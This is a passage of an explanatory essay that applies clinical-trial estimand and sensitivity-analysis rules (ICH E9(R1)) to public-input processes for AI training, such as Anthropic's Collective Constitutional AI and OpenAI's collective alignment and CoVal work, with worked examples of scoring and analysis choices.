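# Clinical-trial sensitivity analysis rules as a template for public input to AI training

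## What drug trials must show, and how public input reaches an AI model

A sensitivity analysis tests whether a study's conclusion holds when the analyst changes an assumption behind the main result and reanalyses the same data. Regulators who license medicines expect drug companies to do this with their clinical trials, and since 2019 regulators and industry have shared a written guideline for it. The guideline also covers the earlier steps of stating exactly what the trial estimates and settling the method of analysis in advance.

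A public-input process collects votes, rankings or written principles from many people to set how an AI model behaves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each run one with about a thousand participants. Neither company had rules for the analysis comparable to those for drug trials.

The gap matters because researchers make many choices between collecting the public's answers and reporting a result. Suppose a company asks a thousand people how its chatbot should behave. It gets back tens of thousands of votes, many of them on statements that overlap or make little sense, and nobody can train a model on those votes as they stand. The company's researchers throw out some statements, merge others, sort the voters into groups, pick a scoring rule, set a cutoff for the top-scoring statements and rewrite the ones that remain. The company then reports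 a single list as the principles the public chose. Another team making equally sensible choices might have ended up with much the same list or a rather different one, and readers can't tell which from the final list alone. Drug regulators have been working on a closely related question since at least the 1990s.

### The parts of a drug trial

A trial of a new drug tries to compare what happened to patients who took it with what would have happened to the same patients if they had not. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so investigators randomly assign patients to a group that takes the drug or to a comparison group (trialists call the groups "arms"). Random assignment makes the arms similar on average in age, severity of illness, and even characteristics nobody measured. If the arms later differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, that is evidence that the treatment caused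 the difference. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for the American market, calls randomization "a cornerstone of controlled clinical trials" in *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021).

Patients in the comparison arm often take a placebo, a treatment that looks like the drug but has no active ingredient. People who think they are being treated tend to report feeling better, and many illnesses improve on their own. Both also happen in the placebo arm, so investigators can subtract them from the improvement seen in the drug arm. This works best under blinding, where patients, and usually their doctors and assessors, don't know who gets which treatment.

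The endpoint is the outcome by which the investigators judge the drug, such as blood pressure after twelve weeks or survival at five years. Once they have measured the endpoint in both arms, they usually report a p value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they found if the drug did nothing. By convention, a result with a p value below 0.05 is "statistically significant". People often misread the p value as the probability that the drug works. Its calculation also assumes that the analysts would have run the same analysis whatever the data had looked like.

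The sponsor, usually a company but sometimes a university or public body, runs the trial and wants the drug approved. The regulator is the agency that decides whether to approve it. Sponsors first run small exploratory trials to find a dose or see whether an idea is promising. Later they run confirmatory trials, in which they state a hypothesis beforehand and test it to settle whether the drug works. Regulators are strictest about confirmatory trials, and the FDA says it is most interested in applying the principles of its guidance to them.

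### Recommendations with an approval behind them

That guidance comes from the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH), in which drug regulators and the drug industry agree on common technical standards. With common standards, a company need not repeat a study to satisfy a second country. Experts from both sides draft each guideline and work towards consensus, and the member regulators then adopt it in their own jurisdictions. The statistical guideline, E9, dates from 1998. ICH endorsed an addendum, E9(R1), in November 2019, and the FDA issued the addendum as its own guidance in May 2021.

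Under E9(R1), the sponsor first turns the trial's objective into an estimand, a precise statement of the quantity the trial is meant to estimate, and then picks a method of analysis. Every method relies on assumptions, so the sponsor also plans sensitivity analyses that estimate the same quantity with those assumptions relaxed.

None of this is law. The FDA labels the guidance "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" and explains that "should" means recommended, not required. A sponsor may take another approach if it satisfies the statutes and regulations. But a company cannot lawfully market a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and the FDA can refuse if the evidence does not persuade its reviewers. A sponsor that departs from E9(R1) therefore has to convince those reviewers that its alternative is good enough, after spending years and a great deal of money on the trial.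 Most would rather discuss the analysis with the FDA before the trial, and the FDA invites sponsors to contact it about alternatives.

### Collective Constitutional AI, 2023

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, trained a language model on principles from the American public. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) wrote that they believed it was the first model anyone had fine-tuned on principles from a public process. The models are now several generations old, and Anthropic has since changed the kind of document it trains on. The project is still worth studying in detail because the researchers recorded nearly every decision and published the votes and the code that turned them into principles.

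The name comes from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of short principles in plain language. During training, a model produces pairs of responses to a prompt, and a model then picks the response in each pair that better fits a given principle. The final model learns from those picks. Since the constitution is a list of sentences, anyone could in principle write it, and the researchers wanted the public to do so.

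They recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company and balanced the sample by age, gender, income and geography. They could not balance it by race because the company did not track race in a usable way. They also screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, after a pilot without that filter had produced poor data, so the sample was slightly narrower than the general public.

Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 starter statements and required each participant to vote on 30 statements (or on all of them, while there were fewer than 30) before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per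 person, but with 1,002 participants the average is about 38. The 34 is the average number of votes per submitted statement.

The researchers then moderated the statements using criteria they had set beforehand. They removed those that were duplicates, unintelligible, hateful or off-topic, and reworded others so they could keep them. That left 275, about a quarter of those submitted. Even if all the votes had been on these 275, an average of about 139 of the 1,002 participants would have voted on each. The agreement figures that follow are therefore estimates from a fraction of the participants.

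To find statements with support in every opinion group, the researchers first had to identify the groups, which they did with the standard Polis procedure. Each participant is represented as a row of agreements and disagreements. Principal components analysis finds the two directions along which the rows differ most, which gives every participant a position on a flat map. K-means clustering then splits the map into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the nearest of several centers and adjusting the centers until they stop moving. This produced two opinion groups.

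Then they scored each statement by its group-aware consensus. For a statement $s$ and a set of opinion groups $G$, the score is the estimated probability that a random member of a group agrees with the statement, multiplied across all the groups:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. Because it multiplies the groups' agreement rates instead of averaging them, a low rate in any one group pulls the whole score down, however small that group is. Suppose 95 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other agree with a statement. Its score is 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. If the first group holds 70 percent of the participants, more than three quarters of all participants agree with the statement, yet it scores far below one that 80 percent of each group agree with (0.64). The researchers chose the measure for this reason, to protect against a "tyranny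 of the majority". Scores for the real statements ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

The researchers acknowledged that they had no natural cut-off score for including public statements. They counted 95 separate ideas in the constitution that Anthropic was already using for Claude. Then they split the public's statements into separate ideas too, and took statements from the highest score down until they had 95 ideas. The last statement included had a score of about 0.723, which became the effective cut-off. With two groups, this corresponds to roughly 85 percent agreement in each.

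Huang and colleagues had an engineering reason. They had not altered the training algorithm, and they thought it more likely to work on a constitution of about the usual length and density. Matching also made the two constitutions easier to compare. These are good reasons, but they have nothing to do with how much agreement a principle should have before a model follows it. The researchers themselves list alternatives: a different threshold, a count of principles instead of ideas, or no threshold, with every statement kept and weighted by its score during training.

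Three people then independently merged duplicate statements by hand and settled their differences by discussion, so that an idea would not count more than once because several participants had thought of it. The training method needs instructions of the form "Choose the response that...", so the researchers reworded each principle to fit, changing as little as they could. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's own. The public's version puts more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and tends to promote good behavior more than it forbids bad behavior.

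Finally, the researchers trained two models, one on each constitution, and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds. The two models scored similarly on most tests.

Someone had to choose the screening question, the moderation rules, the number of groups, the score, the cut-off, the merges and the wording. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that several of these steps introduce "researcher degrees of freedom", the standard statistical term for choices that an analyst could defensibly have made another way. They sensibly used a numerical score where possible, had several people work independently, and kept rewording to a minimum. These measures reduce the chance that one person's taste influenced the final list, but they do not measure how much the list would have changed under a different set of defensible choices.

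### OpenAI's collective alignment and CoVal, 2025–2026

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, and is more detailed than a list of one-line principles. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes how the company tested the existing Spec by asking about a thousand people for their preferences and comparing their answers with it.

The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. OpenAI picked prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers and showed participants four possible responses to each. Participants ranked the four, explained their ranking, scored criteria for a good answer and wrote criteria of their own. Each person worked through 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Spec.

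To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI researchers built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model instructed to rank the same four responses according to the Spec. When GPT-5 Thinking served as the Ranker, participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

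The 80 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. OpenAI notes that the Spec leaves a good deal open to interpretation, so a different model used as the Ranker might read it differently. It adds that the Ranker had earlier training on human preference data, which probably affects its reading. The second point seems the bigger problem, because a model that has learned what people tend to like will agree with them to some extent whatever text it is given, and the 80 percent figure does not separate that from agreement with the Spec.

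OpenAI then used the disagreements to propose new wording in two ways. In an automated loop, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes, and kept those that made the Ranker agree more closely with the crowd. In the other loop, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher caught things that the automated loop missed. For example, the researcher could infer what participants would want in a conversation with an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated loop could handle far more data, but its results depended on which model it used.

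In the final step, OpenAI staff weighed each proposal against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that a ranking of four responses cannot show, such as large-scale political manipulation. They adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility". The company said it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Spec's order of authority, so the public had the best chance of changing defaults that users can already override. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant, and it lists this among the study's limitations.

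Five months later, members of the same team released the data in a form that others can rework. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the criteria people gave rather than the rankings. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. Nobody else saw the added criteria, so each has only its author's rating.

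Language-model classifiers removed unusable entries, leaving 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. The researchers published two versions. CoVal-full contains all of these criteria, including ones that contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion is to leave out moral and religious commentary and another is to include the Islamic context. CoVal-core has at most four criteria per prompt, which the researchers chose, with a language model's help, because they were highly rated and compatible with each other. The researchers warn that CoVal-core often reflects whichever views were dominant among the participants.

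Either version can serve as a scoring sheet for a model's answers. With CoVal-full, an answer earns points for each criterion it satisfies, and the points for criterion $i$ are

$$\bar{r}_i \cdot n_i^{1/4}$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is its average rating and $n_i$ the number of people who rated it. The researchers divide the total by the highest total achievable. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more weight, but only a little: a criterion with sixteen raters counts twice as much as one with a single rater and the same average. A square root would have made that four times. The researchers say openly that theirs is not the only way to do it or necessarily the best, and that other prompts, populations and aggregation choices would give other scores.

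They did test the scores on new rankings. They recruited 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 newcomers from 31 countries, to rank three new sets of answers on 140 of the prompts: the crowd's earlier favorite, a rewrite of it that followed the criteria, and a rewrite for general quality. When two answers had different scores, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The match with the crowd's combined ranking was about 75 percent, higher as one would expect, since averaging smooths out disagreements between people. CoVal-full and CoVal-core, two quite different summaries of the same ratings, put pairs of these answers in the same order about 90 percent of the time. This is a robustness check on how responses are scored, but it doesn't directly show whether OpenAI's changes to the Model Spec would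 have survived a different analysis.

### What the companies did in 2026

The public input that the two companies described in 2026 looks more like consultation than voting, except for CoVal, whose data come from the 2025 study.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in early 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the text as "a crucial part of our model training process" and says that it directly shapes how Claude behaves. Unlike the list that the 2023 participants helped to write, the new constitution is a long explanation of what the company wants and why. A thousand people can vote on "AI should be respectful", but it is much less clear how they would vote on several pages of connected reasoning, or what a researcher would do with the result.

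The company has also used an AI interviewer to ask Claude users about their hopes and fears, over one week in December 2025, and it published the findings in March 2026. Nearly 81,000 people took part, about eighty times as many as in the 2023 sample, and Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that they spanned 159 countries and 70 languages. But the participants already used Claude and chose to answer, and they discussed how AI might help or harm them without deciding on any principle. The team behind the study reports in Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* that its research feeds into changes to Claude's behavior. No published rule links interviews to changes in the way the 0.723 cut-off linked votes to principles.

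In May the company described talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) expresses the hope that such talks "might inform" the constitution, the values the company trains into Claude and the behaviors it tests for. One of them has already led to an experiment. Scholars of character formation had spoken of the mentor who acts as an outside conscience, so Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Rates of misaligned behavior fell markedly on several internal tests. The company is still working out how much of this came from the reminder and how much from the pause. (A trial designer would want another arm, in which the tool returns something irrelevant.)

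Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from across its departments approves the final text, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). The company says there that many changes since the first version have come from public feedback, through forms, published criticism and efforts to gather "democratic inputs". It also says it continues to invest in collective alignment, the effort behind its public survey.

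Then, on October 29, OpenAI reorganized the whole document. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most of the detailed rules on style are gone. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the company wants models that can exercise judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, and that it is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. Neither that article nor Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a vote or survey behind the reorganization.

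Hitzig and colleagues explain that the prompts in the 2025 study were based on particular sections of the February 2025 edition of the Spec, including one on refusing "neutrally and succinctly". The figure of 80 percent agreement therefore applies to a text that OpenAI has since rewritten. It may still be about right. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) went through the changes line by line and found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. But only a new comparison could show whether the public agrees with the current Spec to the same degree.

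Microsoft also published such a document in September, Constantin notes. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe that frontier developers around the world have begun writing them with little independent guidance. The paper offers some guidance, eight open problems, and recommendations to companies and governments. Developers are free to ignore this advice, just as drug companies are free to ignore E9(R1), but a drug company that does so risks its drug's approval.

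## Stating exactly what is being estimated

Under E9(R1), a drug company should first state what quantity its trial is meant to estimate. ICH (2021), a set of training slides for the guideline, shows why this is needed with a trial of the diabetes drug dapagliflozin. The company and the FDA used the same data to answer different questions because they had never agreed on which question the trial should answer.

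The endpoint was the change in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, after 24 weeks. Some patients needed a second drug during the trial, called rescue medication. The company excluded every reading taken after rescue and carried forward the patient's last earlier reading instead. The FDA's reviewer used all the readings, including those taken after rescue. So the company was estimating, roughly, what dapagliflozin would do if no rescue medication were available, and the reviewer was estimating what happens when patients start on dapagliflozin and then get whatever else they need. Both are reasonable things to want to know, but the company had built its main analysis around the one the regulator cared about less.

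### What "intention to treat" left open

The original 1998 guideline did have a rule, the intention-to-treat principle, for patients who depart from the plan. Under this principle, investigators assess the effect of deciding to give a treatment, regardless of how much of it each patient takes. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), the official text of E9(R1), separates the principle into three instructions. Investigators should include every relevant patient, analyze each one in the arm they were randomly assigned to, and keep measuring patients who stop treatment and use those measurements.

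Many trialists followed the first two and forgot the third. According to the training slides, protocols often cited intention to treat only to say which patients were in the analysis. *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025) similarly notes that many published analyses were called intention to treat even though follow-up had stopped once participants went off the plan. A patient whose measurements end at week six can still count as "included", but someone then has to supply a value for week 24, and how they do it determines which question the trial answers.

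Even a properly done intention-to-treat analysis estimates only one effect, and it may not be the most useful one. ICH's experts describe a placebo-controlled trial of an effective drug in which patients who aren't improving can take a rescue drug that also works. Far more patients on placebo will need the rescue drug, so the two groups' results end up closer together, and the tested drug looks weaker than it would if doctors had no rescue drug to offer.

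### From an objective to an estimand

ICH released a draft of E9(R1) for consultation in August 2017. The final version sets the order of work: objective, estimand, estimator (the method that turns the data into a number), and sensitivity analysis. The estimand describes what the outcomes would be in the same patients under each treatment. ICH's experts say trialists had tended to work in the opposite direction, choosing a method first and leaving readers to deduce the question from it.

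Some quantities of interest cannot be estimated reliably, so ICH expects sponsors to go back and revise the estimand until it is both relevant and feasible to estimate. However, sponsors should not choose the question to suit a convenient method.

An estimand has four attributes:

- the treatment, and whatever the sponsor compares it with;
- the population of patients the question is about;
- the variable, which is another word for the endpoint;
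- the population-level summary, such as a difference between averages or a ratio of risks.

Most statisticians add a fifth attribute, the handling of intercurrent events. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, argue that ICH did not intend this. The ICH text seems to support their reading, but the disagreement makes little practical difference because the sponsor has to deal with these events either way.

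An intercurrent event is one that happens after treatment starts and affects what a measurement means or whether it exists. For example, if a patient switches to another drug, investigators can still measure her blood pressure, but the reading no longer reflects the first drug alone. If she dies, they can no longer measure it.

Missing data are values that would be meaningful for the estimand but that nobody collected. A patient who stops taking the drug has had an intercurrent event, whereas one who moves away and stops coming to the clinic leaves missing data. Some patients do both. The sponsor deals with intercurrent events by making the question more precise, and with missing data by making statistical assumptions about the absent values.

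Treating deaths as missing data can produce meaningless results. One of ICH's examples is based on a real trial of a treatment for maintaining weight and functioning in cancer patients near the end of life. Some patients died before the final measurement at week 12, and the analysts used a statistical model to fill in their week-12 results. A better model would not have helped, because patients who had died had no week-12 results to estimate.

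### Five strategies for a patient who stops

ICH describes five strategies for handling an intercurrent event, and each defines a different question for the trial to answer. For example, a trial might have 100 patients in the drug arm. Eighty stay on the drug and improve by 10 points on a symptom scale. The other twenty stop early, but the investigators keep measuring them, and they improve by 2 points. The placebo arm improves by 4 points on average, and for simplicity, nobody in it stops early.

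The treatment policy strategy uses everyone's final score, whether or not they stopped. It estimates the effect of putting patients on the drug, knowing that some won't keep taking it:

$$\frac{80 \times 10 + 20 \times 2}{100} - 4 = 8.4 - 4 = 4.4$$

A hypothetical strategy estimates what the effect would have been if nobody had stopped. If the 20 would have done as well as the other 80, the drug arm would have improved by 10 points and the effect is 6. This estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and people often stop a drug because it isn't working for them. If the 20 had continued but improved by only 5 points, the drug arm would have averaged 9 and the effect would be 5. The data can't show how much these patients would have improved, because nobody observed them continuing.

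ICH also wants the sponsor to explain the imagined scenario. "If the patient had not taken rescue medication" could mean either that no such drug was available or that the patient didn't need one. ICH is fairly comfortable with scenarios in which the drug was unavailable, but much more doubtful about imagining that patients who stopped treatment because of side effects had continued.

With a composite variable strategy, the sponsor makes the event part of the outcome. Stopping might count as a failure, scored as zero improvement even if the patient's symptoms later changed. The drug arm's average is then 8 and the effect is 4. This is often the natural way to handle death. Cancer trials, for example, commonly measure how long patients survive without their tumor growing, so death is already part of the outcome. Choosing a meaningful score is difficult, since a patient who stops because of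 a rash has not done as badly as one who dies.

The while-on-treatment strategy uses each patient's results only up to the event. If the 20 had improved by 6 points when they stopped, the drug arm averages 9.2 and the effect is 5.2. The strategy suits a treatment for symptoms in terminal illness, where the question is how patients felt while alive. It can mislead when the drug itself causes people to stop, so ICH also asks sponsors to report how long patients stayed on treatment.

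Finally, a principal stratum strategy changes the population. The sponsor might ask about the effect only in patients who would be able to stay on the drug if they got it. The 80 who stayed should then be compared only with the placebo patients who would also have stayed on the drug, not with the whole placebo arm, which would give 6 again. These patients make up about four fifths of the placebo arm, but nobody knows which ones they are. Suppose they would improve by 4.5 on placebo and the rest by 2, which gives the arm its average of 4. The effect in the stratum is then 10 minus 4.5, or 5.5, but a different assumed split would change it.

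One small trial has now yielded effects from 4 to 6 without anyone making an arithmetical mistake. Something similar happens in practice. Cro, Kahan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are*, cite a trial that compared weekly with daily insulin. The estimated difference in HbA1c was 0.18 percentage points if everyone had kept to the regimen without extra treatment, and 0.09 regardless of what they took. (Both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no difference, so the doubling shouldn't be taken too literally.)

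Hernán and colleagues dispute that all five strategies define a question. They object that "while on treatment" specifies which data to use, so it is part of an estimator. They also see little use in principal strata, since a doctor can't prescribe to a group that nobody can identify. They prefer to start with a target trial, the trial that would answer the question, and write its protocol with a full description of when patients should stop or switch treatment.

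Suppose the treatment in the example is "take the drug, but stop if there are serious side effects", and the 20 patients who stopped did so for that reason. They followed the treatment exactly, so the 4.4 is the effect of following it. The 6 is the effect of forcing patients to continue, which no sensible doctor would do. Hernán has spent years developing the target-trial approach and is not neutral, but the argument is persuasive on this point.

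### How often trials state an estimand

Journal articles rarely state exactly what a trial is estimating. Cro and colleagues reviewed 255 randomized trials published in 2020 in six leading medical journals. None fully stated its estimand, and only four tried. Statisticians could work out the estimand from the methods in 117 trials, or 46 percent. Some of these estimands were odd. Patients died in 24 trials, and 19 of those trials estimated the effect as if nobody had. Many of the 255 trials began before E9(R1) existed, so calling these omissions non-compliance would be unfair.

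Newer reviews also found few stated estimands. Piazza, Wallace and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating estimand considerations in adaptive trials*, reviewed 146 protocols and analysis plans from 2023 for trials whose design can change partway through. Five stated a primary estimand, and three of those were complete. Siriwardena, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Defining estimands in anaesthesia clinical trials*, found no stated estimand in 139 anesthesia trials from 2020 to mid-2024, and could infer one in only 27.

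Most of these trials came from universities and other non-commercial sponsors, which usually aren't seeking regulatory approval. Companies seem to do better. In *Are estimands being correctly used?*, Clark, Wicentowski and colleagues (2025) searched 29,212 applications made from 2011 to 2020 to the UK body that oversees ethical review of health research. They found 81 that tried to define an estimand, at least 76 of them from industry. The number rose from about three a year before the draft guideline to 23 in the year after adoption. That is only about 2 percent of that year's applications, but the pattern suggests that people define estimands when someone with power over them asks them to.

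Sponsors don't necessarily write these definitions well. In 35 of the 81 protocols, the sponsor wrongly defined the population as the patients who would be in the analysis rather than the patients the question was about. Six protocols wrongly listed missing data as an intercurrent event. Of the 15 that used a hypothetical strategy for patients who stopped treatment for unspecified reasons, 11 did not explain how the imagined scenario would come about. The proportion of correct definitions hardly changed after ICH adopted the guideline.

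The guideline itself may be part of the problem. The Estimands Implementation Working Group, sponsored by European drug-industry bodies, sent ICH a list of points that its members still found unclear after more than five years of use. The list appears in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which reuses the guideline's title. The first item is the phrase "clinical question of interest", which ICH never defines even though the whole framework depends on it. Some people take it to mean the trial's general purpose, and others the estimand in plain words.

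Intercurrent events cause more trouble. ICH says they occur after treatment starts, but patients in some cell therapy trials can drop out while they wait for their treatment to be made. If a laboratory spoils a blood sample, some trialists call that an intercurrent event because no measurement exists. Others call it missing data because the patient did have a blood value, and they are surely right. Trialists also disagree about whether to list every possible event or only the likely ones. And ICH describes an event under the treatment policy strategy as irrelevant to the effect and, a paragraph later, as part of the treatments, which can hardly both be true.

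In the complaint most relevant to public input, some companies told the group that they had agreed on an estimand with a regulator before the trial, but that the regulator asked for a different one after the results were in and gave it more weight. This is the companies' account, and a regulator may have had good reasons, but an agreed estimand evidently does not always bind both sides. Clinicians tend to regard the subject as statistics and stay out of the discussion, even though the choice of question is largely a medical one.

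### An estimand for the 2023 public vote

Huang and colleagues wanted a model whose behavior is "consistent with a public's preferences for its behavior". In ICH's terms, this is an objective. They were more careful than most, and insisted that anyone using their method state which public they mean. But they went from the objective to a scoring formula, the group-aware consensus, without stating what quantity the formula was meant to estimate. Here is one possible statement, alongside the drug example.

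| Attribute | Drug example | Public vote |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Everyone with the illness who meets the entry criteria | All US adults |
| Treatment | The drug, compared with placebo | No comparison; instead, the conditions of asking: a short introduction, and no discussion |
| Variable | Improvement on the symptom scale | Whether the person agrees that a chatbot should follow the statement, in the wording that goes into training |
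| Summary | Difference between the average improvements | Share who agree in each opinion group, multiplied across the groups |
| Intercurrent events | Stopping: use the final score anyway | Passing: count as not agreeing |

For each statement, the quantity being estimated is the product, across opinion groups, of the share of each group that would agree a chatbot should follow it if every American adult read it. They would read the statement in its final wording, after a short introduction and without discussing it.

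Each row involves a choice that the company could have made differently. For the population, Huang and colleagues expected little bias from screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But that figure could also be a reason to worry, because it leaves out about two in five adults. A company might reasonably want only the views of people who know what a chatbot is, but it should then say so in the estimand. Otherwise it risks letting whoever ends up in the analysis define the population, a mistake that Clark and colleagues found in many protocols.

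Investigators face much the same choice of summary when they randomize whole groups, such as schools or villages. If a program works well in small villages and badly in large ones, the average effect per village will be higher than the average effect per villager, so investigators need to say which they want. Bi, Copas and Kahan (2026), in *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials*, reviewed 73 such trials and could not tell in 63 percent of them. Multiplying agreement rates across opinion groups, whatever their size, is a choice of the same kind. In response, trialists have extended E9(R1) with the *CRT-Estimands Framework*, which sets out the attributes that investigators should describe when they randomize groups. A similar extension seems possible for public votes.

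### When participants pass, quit or change their minds

In a clinical trial, events such as death or taking rescue medication can affect what the data mean. In a public-input process, the most common event of this kind is probably a participant passing on a statement. Suppose there are two opinion groups. In each, 80 percent agree with statement A, 10 percent disagree and 10 percent pass, while 84 percent agree with statement B and 16 percent disagree. The group-aware consensus counts only "agree" votes, so a pass lowers a statement's score as much as a disagreement does, and B wins by 0.71 to 0.64. But if we want to know how people with an opinion divide, we exclude the passes. A's agreement then rises to 89 percent in each group, and A wins by 0.79 to 0.71.

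The first approach is a composite strategy, which counts a pass as a failure to endorse. The second resembles a principal stratum strategy, which looks only at people who have a view. A third, hypothetical strategy could estimate how those who passed would have voted if someone had explained the statement to them. The composite strategy seems best for a rule that a chatbot will apply to everyone, because it requires actual support, but it penalizes technical or badly worded statements.

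Passes may not have mattered much in 2023. Huang and colleagues measured how divisive each statement was, and the median was 0.23 with an adjustment for passes and 0.25 without it. That suggests passes were fairly uncommon on a typical statement, but the statements at risk of falling below the cut-off were not typical.

Quitting is harder to classify. Under E9(R1), someone who closes the browser after ten votes because dinner is ready has left missing data, and the analyst has to make assumptions about the votes they would have cast. Someone who closes it because they think a company shouldn't put such questions to a vote has expressed a view about the whole exercise. An analyst could count that person as agreeing with nothing (a composite strategy) or estimate how they would have voted had they stayed. The company would need to know why people left to choose sensibly. ICH recommends that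 sponsors plan to collect reasons for missing data in trials, and a one-line question on the exit page would capture some of the reasons here.

Some processes also let participants hear arguments and vote again. Suppose 50 percent agree with a statement at first and 65 percent agree after a discussion. The first figure is the public's current opinion, and using it resembles the while-on-treatment strategy because it only counts responses from before the event, which here is the discussion. The second describes people who took part in the discussion. Supporters of deliberation usually want to know what the whole public would think if everybody had heard the arguments, which neither figure quite measures. That is a hypothetical estimand, and it rests on the assumption that people who agree to sit through a discussion respond to it much as everyone else would.

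Rewording is perhaps the most serious of these events, because it can happen after everyone has voted. The researchers merged one statement about giving users thoughtful and truthful answers with another about helping people with information honestly. Nobody voted on the combined sentence. Suppose that 90 percent of each opinion group had agreed with each half, and that agreeing with the whole means agreeing with both. Between 80 and 90 percent of each group would then agree with the merged version, depending on how many people disagreed with both halves. With two groups, its score could range from 0.64 to 0.81, so it could fall on either side of the effective cut-off of 0.723.

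Applying the votes to the new wording treats the change as irrelevant, much like a treatment policy strategy. Under a hypothetical strategy, the researchers would estimate how the same people would have voted on the new wording. The comparison with trials is weaker here, because patients stop taking a drug for their own reasons, whereas the researchers change the wording themselves. This difference also makes the problem easier to solve, because a company can show the final wording to a new sample of people and ask them to vote, while a trial sponsor can't go back and make patients continue.

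For a trial that uses the treatment policy strategy, ICH suggests an additional estimand for the event itself, such as the proportion of patients in each arm who took rescue medication. A public vote could do the equivalent by printing the pass rate, the quitting rate and the extent of any rewording next to each statement's score, which would take almost no extra work.

### Whether a trial estimand suits a question about one public

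The "treatment" row in the table is an imperfect analogy. An estimand in ICH's sense compares two treatments, whereas "what this public wants" concerns one population in one situation, with no second condition to compare. A company could compare two ways of asking the question, but that would measure how the way of asking affects the answers.

The comparison between the two trained models in the 2023 project does fit E9(R1). On a test of social bias, for example, the public's model had lower bias scores than Anthropic's in all nine categories. In this test, the public constitution is the treatment, Anthropic's own constitution is the comparison, the test questions are the population, and the bias score is the variable. E9(R1) is therefore better suited to studying how the public's principles affected the model than to studying which principles the public wanted.

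Social scientists define estimands in a way that suits public input better. *What Is Your Estimand?* (Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart, 2021) argues that every quantitative study must state what it is estimating in terms that make sense outside any statistical model. The researcher first sets a theoretical estimand, which consists of a quantity for each person and a population to summarize it over. The quantity can be a comparison between two treatments or a plain fact about the person, so descriptive questions are as legitimate as causal ones. The researcher then links this to an empirical estimand, which involves only observable data, states the assumptions that connect the two, and finally chooses a statistical method.

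For the public vote, the theoretical quantity is whether a given adult would agree with a given statement under the stated conditions. (People may not have settled preferences of this kind.) The empirical quantity is the agreement rate among the screened participants who saw the statement. To infer the first from the second, the researchers must assume that people unfamiliar with AI would vote like those who know it, and that participants who never saw a statement would vote like those who did. The second assumption applies to most participants, since at most about one in seven voted on the average statement. Those who voted were not a random selection either, because a statement submitted late could reach only the people who were still voting or had yet to arrive.

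An estimand must make sense outside the model, which is awkward for the group-aware consensus because its opinion groups depend on a clustering algorithm. If the algorithm had found three groups instead of two, the score would have been the product of three numbers and would have measured something else. Researchers could define the groups in advance, by region or party for example, but this would lose much of the appeal of Polis, which can find divisions of opinion that don't follow demographic lines. It might be better to fix the number of groups and define them as those the algorithm would find if every adult voted on every statement. That is hard to picture, but the resulting score would be a definite quantity that a sample could estimate.

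The scoring rule for OpenAI's CoVal data, whose weights grow with the fourth root of the number of raters, has a worse version of this problem. If OpenAI had recruited twice as many people for each prompt, every ready-made criterion would have had twice as many raters, while a criterion that a participant wrote would still have had one. The ready-made criteria would have gained about 19 percent in weight relative to the others, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

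## Fixing the analysis before the results are seen

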